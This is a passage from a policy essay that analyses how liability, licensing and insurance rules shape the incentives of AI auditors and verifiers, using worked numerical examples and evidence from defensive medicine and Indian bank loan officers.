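Hadfield and Clark (2026) make the fullest case for licensing in *Regulatory Markets*. They propose that a government license several private regulators and require AI companies to hire one of them. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators would work out how to achieve them. A company could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but in theory not to a more lenient one, because every regulator would have to achieve the required results to keep its licence.

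Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a demand such as "fairness" into a test for AI, and that companies have more of that knowledge but lack the public's authorisation to decide what counts as fair or how much risk is acceptable. They hope a market in regulation would attract investors and engineers to testing AI, much as the market in AI products attracts them to building it.

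They illustrate the idea with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A government worried about biological weapons would appoint experts to license red-teaming companies. The experts would assess whether a company's methods justified high confidence that the models it approved could not help anyone make such weapons. Developers of the most advanced models would then have to hire a licensed company.

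Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed a voluntary version. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a private body would audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that met the standard would get a safe harbour from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke the body's licence for negligence, for example if the body ignored a developer's failure to comply.

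The threat of losing the licence serves the same purpose as damages in the earlier model. If the verifier already bears 5% of the harm, the expected loss from revocation after a false clearance must be about 16 units to restore the 10% threshold. If the government revokes the licence after only half of all false clearances, the licence must be worth about 32 units, or sixteen times the business the verifier loses by blocking a system. If the government seldom revokes licences, the verifier would remain almost as lenient as before.

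Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite as precedents the credit rating agencies, which were protected from liability for their errors, and the American aviation regulator's poor oversight before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand companies, and that rival regulators would have a motive to expose a cheat. But they accept that the scheme cannot work if the government is unwilling to supervise anyone.

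They also doubt that a market with only two or three developers could support competing regulators, which is a serious problem for the most advanced AI because few companies build it. A verifier with three equal clients loses a third of its income when one leaves, so F is large in the market where a false clearance could do the most damage.

Others doubt that licensing would secure independence. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a post also wary of sweeping government oversight, discusses independent verification organisations under a heading that includes the words "Illusions of Independence". A legal duty to hire a reviewer does not ensure a thorough review either. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only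 to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan, however, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show.

### Making insurers do the verifying

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that licensed verifiers would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, because developers would choose and pay them. The government would need the expertise to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments before it could revoke the licences of lenient ones, and if it had that expertise, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers. Weil thinks a safe harbour makes the problem worse, because the developer then has no incentive to reduce risk except by meeting the conditions for protection.

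Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk also pays for the harm. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, but would not have to judge which models were safe. Insurers could hire the same experts that a verification organisation would, or pay an independent firm to assess the risk. They would monitor the developer throughout the policy and could demand repairs as a condition of cover.

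Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Defenders of private verification often cite it as a success. Weil points out that it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment would cause fires. It earned its authority while it answered to these insurers, who paid for its mistakes.

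Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which looks like the conflict of interest Weil wants to avoid. He thinks this does little damage for products like toasters, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a reliable mark. Advanced AI can harm people who neither bought nor used it, so its customers have less reason to insist on a strict review. His closer parallel is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group funded by car insurers that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't choose the car, but insurers pay when it hits them.

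An insurer can also charge more for a riskier system, which a reviewer on a fixed fee cannot. Suppose the insurer must pay for all 90 units of harm if a system is dangerous, and charges exactly what it expects to pay. Suppose also that the developer would gain the full 10 units that a safe system is worth to society. At a 5% chance of danger, the premium is 4.5 units and the developer's expected gain is 9.5, so the developer buys the cover and releases the system. At 20%, the premium is 18 and the expected gain is 8, so the developer holds the system back. The premium and the expected gain are equal at 10%, which is the right threshold, so the insurer never has to refuse cover to stop the release of systems that are too risky.

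Real cases are more complicated than the example. If a developer captures only part of its system's value to society, even an accurate premium would keep some worthwhile systems off the market. Weil's policies would also cover a year of a developer's operations rather than a single release, although a large new training run or a marked jump in capability would prompt a new assessment. The premium would therefore affect how carefully a developer works in general more than whether it releases a particular model.

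### Whether insurers would overcharge or refuse

An insurer that expects to pay for every disaster might protect itself by charging an enormous premium or refusing to quote. If insurance is compulsory and every insurer refuses, the effect is a ban. Even a moderate surcharge affects which systems the developer releases. If the insurer in the example doubles its premium to allow for its own uncertainty, the developer releases a system only when its chance of being dangerous is below about 5.3%.

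Weil answers that insurers who charge too much will lose clients to competitors. He also argues that insurers can set a price without a long record of losses. They covered satellite launches before there was a history of failed launches, and they covered nuclear reactors, through pools formed under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, before any of those reactors had melted down. He expects insurers to charge more when the evidence is thin, and considers this useful because developers could lower their premiums by making their systems easier to test.

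Competition is a good answer to overpricing if several insurers want the business, but a less convincing one if they are all uncertain for the same reason. A surcharge for uncertainty also falls on safe systems that are hard to test, and each one it keeps off the market is a false alarm. Weil writes that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium, the system is working. That is true only if the premium reflects the danger rather than mainly the insurer's ignorance.

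There is already some evidence of insurers refusing to cover AI errors. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. As an example of the claims insurers might face, it describes a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer that is suing Google for $110 million and says false search results cost it $24 million in sales in 2024.

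*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls insurance an "accidental brake" on AI use in America. It argues that the federal government should prepare to cover catastrophic losses that strike many policyholders at once, as it does under the Price-Anderson Act. That Act weakens the nuclear precedent, because reactor insurers did not have to face the largest losses alone.

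Some insurers still cover AI risks. Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now cover some losses from chatbot errors. He thinks a legal requirement to buy insurance would fill the remaining gap, since developers have little reason to insure against damages too large for them to pay. But insurers could still refuse to cover the developers who had to buy it. The Institute for Law & AI, in a post that draws on a broad review of insurance research, concludes that insurers could do a lot to reduce harm from AI, but only if many other conditions are met.

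### The largest disasters

Weil concedes that insurance would not make anyone careful enough about the most extreme risks. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no group of insurers could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. An insurer facing such a claim would be judgment-proof and have no more at stake than a paid auditor. If the insurer in the example can pay only 30 of the 90 units, it will charge for only those 30, and the developer will release systems with up to a 25% chance of danger.

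Potential claims may grow with the size of a disaster, but a reviewer can't lose more money than it has. This weakens the argument that liability makes reviewers most cautious about the most powerful systems. The reviewer may still fear disgrace or prison, which the example leaves out.

Weil would add other measures for these risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All the leading developers might share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American reactor operators do after a nuclear accident. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss. He adds that precautions against ordinary claims, such as securing models against theft and containing them during tests, also make a catastrophe less likely. That seems right, but a developer that buys only as much security as ordinary claims justify will buy too little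 if the worst outcomes would do much more damage.

In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price the risks of AI until the law is clear about who is liable, though they do not discuss Weil's proposal. Both support licensed verifiers, and Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for them. An insurer pays only when the developer owes damages. If courts would hold the developer liable for only half of the harm in the example, the premium halves and the developer's threshold rises to 18%. Compulsory insurance can therefore be too lenient even when the insurer has plenty of money.

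Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to charge developers lower premiums if a licensed organisation has verified them. CSIS also wants governments to license verifiers so that insurers have better information, and Weil would let an insurer hire an independent firm. The remaining dispute is largely about who hires the verifier. A developer usually wants to pass. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the risk if competitors would undercut a premium based on an inflated one, but without competitors it could use an alarming report to justify charging more.

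## The argument that the effect depends on which errors the rule punishes

Both arguments so far describe liability with a single number, the share of the harm that a reviewer pays for after a false clearance. Real rules also differ in whether the reviewer pays for every false clearance or only for careless ones, and in whether a court applies a precise standard of care or decides after the accident what would have been reasonable. Some people therefore think that "liability" is too broad a category, and that the same reviewer could become too cautious under one rule and too lenient under another.

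### Paying for every harm or only for carelessness

The threshold formulas describe strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a reviewer owes nothing for clearing a system whose chance of being dangerous was below the right threshold (10% in the main example). This requires the court to work out that threshold and know how dangerous the system looked at the time. The reviewer would still lose a little by blocking such a system, so they clear it. If the chance is 15%, they lose an average of 0.675 units by clearing the system and about 0.04 by blocking it, so they block it. Their threshold is therefore right, even though they still bear a far larger share of the loss from a false clearance than from a false alarm.

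A negligence rule also limits the damage from setting penalties too high:

| Reviewer's position | Threshold under strict liability | Threshold under negligence with a clear standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 5% of the harm, no pressure from clients | 1.1% | 10% |
| Pays 5% of the harm, loses 2 units of business by blocking | 45% | 45% |
| Pays all of the harm, loses 2 units of business by blocking | 2.3% | 10% |

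In the middle row, the damages are too small to outweigh the lost business, so the reviewer would rather risk a finding of carelessness than lose the client. In the last row, the damages are more than four times the amount that would offset client pressure under strict liability, yet the reviewer is not overcautious under negligence. Negligence therefore has a considerable advantage for a legislator who doesn't know how strong that pressure is.

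But negligence is harder for a court to apply than strict liability. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, explains that economists usually prefer strict liability partly because the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also judge how much care was worth taking and how much the defendant took. In an AI case, the court would have to work out from old test results how dangerous a model should have looked.

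### Gatekeepers who don't share the benefits

Hamdani argues that the usual preference for strict liability is a mistake when applied to gatekeepers. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using its network to swap copyrighted songs through Napster, a file-sharing service. Yale then blocked Napster. It could stop the copying, but the students got most of the value of what passed through its network. If Yale had to pay for all illegal copying, it would give too much weight to the damages and too little to what students lost when it also blocked lawful material. An AI reviewer is in much the same position, since the people who would have used a blocked system bear most of the loss.

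Economists also like strict liability because it makes people do less of a harmful activity. A railroad that pays for every fire its sparks start will run fewer trains through dry fields. Hamdani assumes that this benefit does not carry over to gatekeepers, because the purpose of holding them liable is to prevent other people's misconduct. A reviewer who has to pay for dangers that no test could have found may review fewer systems, which does not improve safety.

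One of Hamdani's remedies is to keep strict liability but reduce the penalties. If the reviewer in the main example paid 0.5% of the harm from a false clearance, the same share they bear of the harm from a false alarm, their threshold would return to 10%. Hamdani warns that this works only for a gatekeeper that loses something whenever it blocks a legitimate user. An auction site does, because it earns a percentage of each sale. A reviewer on a fixed salary who loses nothing by refusing would still block everything, however small the penalty. For such gatekeepers, Hamdani suggests that a court or regulator set the required level of monitoring.

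Strict liability also raises the price of a review. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) examines the objection, familiar from financial auditing, that the higher price may drive away honest clients and leave the wrongdoers. Suppose a reviewer has 80 careful clients and 20 reckless ones and cannot tell them apart. Tests cost 1 unit per client, and the reviewer expects to pay damages of 0.5 units for each careful client and 8 for each reckless one, an average of 2. It therefore has to charge everyone 3 units to cover its costs. If a certificate is worth only 2.5 units to a careful client, all 80 leave, and the fee for the rest rises to 9. The reckless clients may still pay that, because a clean certificate can be worth a great deal to a developer with a danger to hide. If they refuse too, the reviewer has no clients left and closes.

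Better screening would prevent this, because a reviewer that could tell the two groups apart could charge careful developers 1.5 units and keep them. Liability gives the reviewer a reason to improve its screening, and Hamdani treats the choice of rule as a trade-off between this benefit and the higher price. The example also assumes that developers can go without a review. If the law requires one, careful developers have to pay the average price or keep their systems off the market.

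### Vague standards of care

A negligence rule works well in the table because the reviewer knows exactly what the court will accept. The legal standard is usually less exact, closer to "reasonable care". In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a 1985 working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell asked what people do when they cannot tell what standard a court will apply. A journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, followed in 1986.

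They found that uncertainty has two opposite effects. A careless reviewer may escape blame, which weakens the incentive to take care. But a little more care also improves the chance of escaping blame, and a reviewer who escapes it pays nothing, even for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Taking more care than society needs can therefore be worthwhile for the reviewer.

Suppose a dangerous system would do $1 million of harm and each week of testing costs the reviewer $15,000. With no testing, the chance of harm is 10%. It falls to 6% after one week, 4% after two, 3% after three and 2.5% after four. Two weeks is the right amount, because the second week prevents $20,000 of expected harm and the third would prevent only $10,000.

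The law could set one of three standards. Under the clear standard, a reviewer who tests for less than two weeks is careless. Under the fairly vague standard, a court that sees harm will blame the reviewer 100% of the time after no testing, 95% after one week, 50% after two, 5% after three and never after four. Under the very vague standard, the chances for the same amounts of testing are 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%. The table shows society's total cost (testing plus expected harm) and the reviewer's (testing plus expected damages), in thousands of dollars.

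| Weeks of testing | Society | Reviewer, clear standard | Reviewer, fairly vague | Reviewer, very vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 72 | **48** |
| 2 | **70** | **30** | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 45 | **46.5** | 58.5 |
| 4 | 85 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The reviewer tests for two weeks under the clear standard, three under the fairly vague one and only one under the very vague one. After two weeks, the chance of blame is 50% under both vague standards. A third week almost eliminates that risk under the fairly vague standard, which makes the extra testing worthwhile, but lowers it by only 5 percentage points under the very vague one.

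Calfee and Craswell state the condition in general terms. Let x be the level of risk that someone leaves, x\* the best level for society, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that a court will find that level of risk unacceptable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise with x. People are too cautious when:

F′(x\*)L(x\*) > [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*)

Taking more care saves reviewers money by improving their chance of escaping liability. It also reduces harm, but reviewers don't benefit from all of that reduction, because they might have escaped liability anyway. They take too little care when the part that doesn't benefit them is larger than what they save by improving their chance of escape.

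This undermines a common recommendation, which is to divide damages by the chance of being punished when some wrongdoers escape punishment. In the example, that would double the damages. Doubling works under the very vague standard, where the reviewer goes back to two weeks of testing. Under the fairly vague standard, the reviewer still tests for three weeks, and damages would have to fall by about a fifth or more to bring testing back to two weeks.

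The same result follows if the court makes the reviewer pay only for the extra harm that their carelessness caused. Under the fairly vague standard, the reviewer's total is about $39,000 for one week of testing, $35,000 for two and $45,000 for three. Calfee and Craswell show that vagueness cannot cause excess caution under this rule, because someone who barely misses the standard owes almost nothing. But they note that when carelessness only raises the chance of an accident, courts sometimes make the defendant pay for all of the harm. AI cases would often be of this kind, since nobody could be sure whether a third week of testing would have found the danger.

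Vagueness about what counts as careless also affects refusals. Suppose a reviewer found careless pays 4.5 units, and a false alarm costs them 0.05. They will refuse to clear a system with a 5% chance of being dangerous if they think a court would wrongly blame them more than about 21% of the time when such a system turns out to be dangerous. The drawbridge experiment suggests that hindsight could lead courts to make this mistake about that often.

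Two further results from the working paper have opposite implications for AI. Risk aversion strengthens the incentive to be cautious, and a two-person consultancy has more reason to be risk-averse than a large, well-insured firm. But too little care is most likely when the right level of care would reduce the risk almost to zero, as it might for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. This second result depends on courts being as unsure about the standard of care for tiny risks as for ordinary ones.

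Later writers have not settled which effect is usually stronger. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports that uncertainty hurts firms when enforcers are more likely to pursue those who stray furthest from the law. Extra care also protects firms most under those conditions. *Probabilistic Compliance*, which offers an alternative to this kind of model, finds that people tend to comply more when the law is more certain, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. If so, vague rules may make well-advised reviewers too lenient more often than too cautious.

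### A reviewer who errs in both directions

Limits on what a reviewer can pay can make the same person overcautious about some systems and lax about others. Suppose that a false clearance can cost the reviewer at most 4.5 units, because that is all the money they have or because dismissal is the worst thing that can happen to them. A false alarm still costs them 0.05 units and society 10, and clients put no pressure on them. Their threshold stays at about 1.1%, whatever the harm. The right threshold falls as the harm grows:

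| Harm from a false clearance | Right threshold | Reviewer's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 1.1% | Overcautious |
| 900 | 1.1% | 1.1% | About right |
| 9,000 | 0.11% | 1.1% | Too lenient |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.1% | Far too lenient |

The reviewer would block a hiring tool that could do 90 units of harm and has a 5% chance of being dangerous, although society would want it released. But the reviewer would clear a more powerful model that could do 100,000 units of harm and has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Society would lose an average of 1,000 units if that model were released and about 10 if it were blocked, while the reviewer would lose an average of 0.045 units by clearing it and just under 0.05 by blocking it.

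In this example, liability makes reviewers overcautious about the hiring tool and too lenient about the powerful model, so a critic who studied only one of them would be right about that case but wrong to generalize from it. I think this is the best reason to distrust general claims in either direction. The example does assume that reviewers care only about their own losses, and someone who thought a model might kill thousands of people would probably not clear it to save themselves a fraction of a unit.

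Higher damages would not help with the powerful model, because the reviewer already stands to lose everything. Making insurers do the verifying would put more money at stake, though even insurers can run out of money. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, an article on securities fraud, proposes that gatekeepers be strictly liable, with no defence that they were careful, but lets them limit what they owe to a disclosed percentage of the damages. For an AI reviewer, the amount owed would at least grow with the disaster, and readers could tell from a low percentage not to rely too heavily on the certificate. But a reviewer who promised 5% of 100,000 units of damages would still need 5,000 units to pay.

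Another approach is to punish a bad review before anything goes wrong. Suppose inspectors check one review in ten and withdraw a licence worth 4.5 units from any reviewer who cleared a system that the evidence showed was too dangerous. Clearing the powerful model now costs the reviewer at least 0.45 units on average, about ten times as much as before, so they block it. The money at stake is the same, but the reviewer can now lose it without a disaster.

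Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could do this for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American financial auditors. It would set standards, fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

Such a body could also repeat reviews that ended in a refusal. This would be one of the few practical ways to punish false alarms. For the hiring tool, a one-in-ten chance of losing 4.5 units for each refusal of a safe system would raise the reviewer's threshold from 1.1% to 10%. However, punishing a refusal that was sensible on the evidence would be unfair, just as it is unfair to punish a sensible clearance after an accident.

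### Whether liability makes anyone check

Punishing a reviewer also does little good if it does not change how they review. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this problem for people who use AI in their work, such as doctors, lawyers and architects. In the model, an expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, and may ask an AI system for advice. She can then pay to check whether the advice is a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false output. The AI developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent.

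Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor is considering surgery that is worth 1 unit to her but has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm to the patient. Without advice, she would choose the safe treatment. The AI system is reliable 80% of the time, and otherwise its recommendation is a coin toss. If it recommends surgery, the chance of harm falls to about 2.7%. But there is a 13.5% chance that the recommendation is a hallucination, in which case the chance of harm is still 20% and she should not operate.

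If the doctor has to pay for the harm, she loses 1 unit on average when she operates on a hallucinated recommendation. A perfect check is therefore worth about 0.135 units to her, and she will make one if it costs less. If the developer pays for the harm and the doctor has little reputation to lose, she gains by operating whether or not the recommendation is a hallucination, so she has no reason to check.

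Making the expert liable gives her the right incentives but gives the developer no reason to improve the system. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be worthwhile only if it leads her to check and the benefit of checking outweighs the loss in accuracy. As AI improves, making the developer liable may become the better choice. If the system in the example were reliable 96% of the time, a check would be worth only about 0.025 units. De Chiara and colleagues also find that better technology can make outcomes worse, because experts may stop checking when they still should.

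The model also contains a form of overcaution that liability does not directly cause. An expert who can shift liability to the developer may still avoid AI altogether because she expects that she won't bother to check its advice and a bad outcome would hurt her reputation. A hospital's risk manager might reject a useful system for this reason even if the hospital could never be sued over it.

De Chiara and colleagues derive these results theoretically and do not test them on real doctors or lawyers. But their question is a useful one to ask about any rule for reviewers. If evaluators with only an ordinary customer's access had to pay for dangers hidden in the training process, they would raise their fees or find other work, and they would have no new way to find those dangers. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, made a similar point in comments quoted by NTIA. It argued that absolute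 liability for outside auditors rests on the false assumption that they can audit for novel risks, and it preferred to divide liability among developers, the companies that deploy AI and auditors.

### Protection for auditors who follow good practice

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the expert escapes liability only by checking the AI's advice. The conditional safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors works similarly. To qualify, auditors would have to test in good faith, follow rules disclosed in advance and report problems responsibly. They could not copy or misuse sensitive information, or do anything illegal in its own right. In a later dispute, the auditor would have to show that they had met these conditions. This protection is much narrower than blanket immunity under a statute.

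The protection would also bar developers from retaliating outside the courts, for example by suspending an auditor's account for legitimate testing. Developers could offer much of this protection immediately by publishing permission to test their systems and promising not to retaliate against people who find faults.

In the main example, a safe harbour for careful work removes the overcaution completely. A reviewer who follows the required practice and clears a system with a 5% chance of being dangerous no longer fears paying 4.5 units. But the conditions for protection have to cover the reviewer's conclusion as well as the procedure. If they only require certain tests, an auditor who would lose 2 units of business by blocking a system could run every test, find a serious danger, word the report gently and clear the system with full protection.

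Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a liability gap in which nobody is answerable for a harm. Such a gap could open if the law protected both auditors who followed good practice and developers who passed an audit. They warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for "shallow audits by unqualified auditors" would make things worse for almost everyone. They think any case for protecting developers is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented.

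A developer might also commission an audit mainly for its value in court. The Future Society, quoted by NTIA, calls this "liability-washing". A well-designed safe harbour for auditors would not by itself encourage it, since the developer would remain liable, though an audit certificate might still impress a jury.

### Box-ticking

A procedural rule that protects reviewers from blame once they have completed a list of tests may lead them to complete the list and stop thinking. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Several commenters to NTIA made a related criticism. The Cordell Institute, a policy centre, called transparency requirements and bias checks "half-measures", necessary but not enough for accountability. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted firm limits on how companies may build and use AI,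 in addition to procedural protections.

Box-ticking could also keep better tests out of use. Suppose a regulator wrote today's tests into its rules and a reviewer then invented better ones, like those that reduced both kinds of error in the set of 100 systems. Reviewers who replaced the listed tests would lose their legal protection, and those who ran both sets would have to pay for both. Many would stay with the list, and both kinds of error would remain more common than necessary. This problem is worse in AI than in fields like electrical safety because AI tests go out of date faster.

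Punishing reviewers for bad outcomes avoids this problem, because a reviewer who is liable for disasters has a reason to find out which tests work. But it brings back the difficulties of judging by outcomes: reviewers are judged in hindsight, some cannot pay the damages, and disasters are too rare for anyone to learn from. It also gives reviewers no reason to avoid false alarms.

To avoid rigid lists, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. Repeating a sample of audits would also expose reviewers who had filled in the forms without looking for danger. Both ideas should reduce box-ticking, but they make the standard less precise. Auditors who choose their own tests cannot be sure that an inspector or a court will agree with their choices, which is the position Calfee and Craswell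 describe. How much this matters depends on how quickly the risk of blame falls as auditors do more. If they can nearly always avoid blame by recording why they chose each test, they will do so, perhaps at excessive length. If inspectors' verdicts are close to random, auditors will do less than they should.

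## Whether liability changes decisions: doctors, loan officers and public officials

The models of liability all assume that people decide differently when the penalties change. Researchers have tested this mostly outside AI, on people who can be penalized for what they approve, order or refuse. Doctors are the most studied group, because patients in the United States often sue them and states have changed their liability rules many times.

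### What doctors report

Doctors practise "defensive medicine" when they order tests or treatment, or avoid risky patients, mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) reports that 93% of the 824 American physicians surveyed in a 2005 study by Studdert and colleagues said they did this. The physicians' examples included unnecessary antibiotics, biopsies and surgery.

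Estimates of the cost of defensive medicine differ widely. In 2010 Tom Price, a congressman and orthopaedic surgeon, suggested that it took as much as 26% of American health spending. The Fiscal Times' *How Much Does Fear of Malpractice Lawsuits Drive Health Care Costs* (2018) reports that his figure wasn't taken seriously. Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite Mello and colleagues' 2010 estimate of 2–3%, or about $46 billion a year. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994) put the direct costs of the malpractice system, such as insurance premiums, even lower, at under 1% of health costs, so most of the argument is about how doctors behave.

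### Comparing patients who can and cannot sue

A survey can't show what the same doctors would do without the threat of a lawsuit. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, instead studied the effects of changes in malpractice law. They used data on all elderly patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced liability pressure, such as caps on damages, lowered spending on these patients by 5–9%. Deaths and complications did not change substantially.

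These reforms reduced liability but did not remove it. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) studies a setting with no liability for some patients' care. Active-duty American service members cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their dependents can, and both groups can sue a civilian hospital. Settings where some patients can sue and similar patients cannot are rare, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

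Frakes and Gruber used the closure of hospitals on military bases, because directly comparing active-duty patients with their dependents would be misleading. Soldiers are probably healthier than their dependents, and people partly choose where to get care. A closure pushes both groups towards civilian hospitals, but only the active-duty patients gain a right to sue by moving. If their treatment becomes more intensive relative to their dependents' treatment, the new right to sue is a likely reason.

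Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive" evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview published as *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that much of the difference seemed to come from diagnostic tests. They concluded that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on American health spending.

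Both studies suggest that the extra care did patients little good, but a small benefit could have gone undetected. If the extra care costs $500 per patient and saves one life per 5,000 patients, it costs $2.5 million per life saved. Some people would consider that worth paying, and a drop of 0.02 percentage points in the death rate would be hard to detect.

### Why 93% and 5% can both be right

The survey counted doctors who ever practise defensively, so its 93% includes any doctor who orders one needless scan a month and otherwise decides correctly. The other two studies measured how much care changed.

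Almost every doctor can practise defensively even if liability changes spending very little. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients a year and each patient's care costs $2,000. If the doctor orders an unnecessary $400 test for one patient in ten, defensive medicine accounts for $40,000 of the $2 million total, or 2%. If 93% of doctors do this and the rest never do, the average is just under 1.9% of spending.

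Doctors may also exaggerate how much the fear of being sued affects their decisions. Many want weaker malpractice laws, and fear of a lawsuit is a more flattering explanation for a needless scan than habit or the fee. Even an honest doctor who ordered a test partly to help the patient and partly to guard against a lawsuit may find it hard to say whether they would have ordered it without the legal risk.

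But the spending studies could miss some of the effect of liability. A doctor who turns away a risky patient adds nothing to that patient's hospital bill. Military doctors treat both people who can sue and people who can't, and if they use the same routines for everyone, comparing the two groups will understate how much lawsuits shaped those routines. The true effect could be larger than 5%, though these studies don't support a figure near Price's 26%.

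### Indian loan officers and corruption inquiries

Malpractice insurers often pay doctors' damages, but loan officers at India's government-owned banks faced a more personal threat. The law treated them as public servants, so a bad loan could lead to a corruption inquiry, handled by a federal body called the Central Vigilance Commission. Banerjee, Cole and Duflo (2004) quote a bank director who said that fear of prosecution hung over every loan officer "like the sword of Damocles".

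The officers had little to gain by taking risks, because their pay rose mainly with seniority and nobody rewarded them for good loans or penalised them for excessive caution. An inquiry could last for years, and even an officer who was eventually cleared might have lost a promotion or had to move to another post. The commission denied causing a "fear psychosis". It said that of every 100 cases it received, it recommended major penalty proceedings in 28, minor ones in 32, and a warning or exoneration in the other 40. These figures would hardly reassure an officer who wanted to avoid an inquiry altogether, though they may show that the commission was fair.

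Loan officers could avoid blame by repeating an earlier decision. Banerjee and colleagues examined a large public bank's loan files from 1997 to 1999. In 64% of cases where the previous year's credit limit was known, the bank gave the firm exactly the same limit again. Prices were rising by at least 5% a year, so these limits were shrinking in real terms, and in most of these cases the firm's sales had grown. The files do not show that fear was the reason, since renewing someone else's decision also saves an officer work.

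To isolate the effect of inquiries, the researchers examined lending after the commission acted against a named officer. Lending across the officer's whole bank fell by about 3–5% compared with other public banks and stayed lower for up to 18 months. But this estimate used only 87 named officials, and the dates of the actions against them are uncertain. In a later version of the analysis, *Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009), lending was already about 3% lower three months before the recorded date. Colleagues may have heard about the inquiry by then, or the bank may have been in difficulty, which both reduced its lending and attracted investigators.

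The 2009 draft has much better data, with quarterly lending at about 43,000 branches and the dates when banks discovered frauds. The chance that a branch would report a suspected fraud rose from about 1 in 1,250 in an ordinary year to roughly 1 in 40 in the year after a discovery. Some of the increase came from investigators uncovering older frauds by the same people, but honest officers at the branch also had more reason to expect scrutiny.

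Credit normally grew by 3.5% a quarter. In the quarter after a discovery, growth at the affected branch was 3.7 percentage points lower than elsewhere, so its lending barely changed. After two years, the branch was lending nearly 20% less than it would have without the discovery. It had also shifted towards industries whose borrowers were more likely to repay on time.

Part of that decline has causes other than overcaution. Some loans should never have been made, and a branch that has lost a corrupt officer may need time to find honest borrowers. Lending at these branches had also grown unusually fast in some of the quarters before the discovery, so part of the fall may be the end of a boom in corrupt lending.

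Other branches of the same bank in the same town are a cleaner test, since the fraud did not happen there. Their chance of being investigated also rose, but by less than at the affected branch. Their lending growth fell by 0.76 percentage points at first, and the effect soon faded. This supports the view that fear reduces lending, but the effect is far smaller than the 20% at the branch with the fraud. Rival banks did not lend more to make up for the missing credit, so some borrowers probably went without.

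### When fear keeps a bad loan alive

Banerjee and colleagues also found signs that frightened officers kept lending to failing borrowers, a practice known as evergreening. Suppose a firm owes 100 rupees and cannot pay. The officer can report the default now or lend the firm another 120 so it can repay the old loan and keep trading. The new loan increases the bank's loss if the firm fails, but the officer may escape punishment if the firm recovers or the investigators have moved on.

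Whether the officer gains by hiding the default depends on how much the punishment grows with the loss. If losing 120 brings a much heavier penalty than losing 100, the officer is better off admitting the default. In India the penalty seems to have varied little with the size of the loss. The commission published the punishments of senior bank officials, whose cases probably involved large sums. Of these officials, 46 had their pay cut, 21 were dismissed and only one faced criminal charges.

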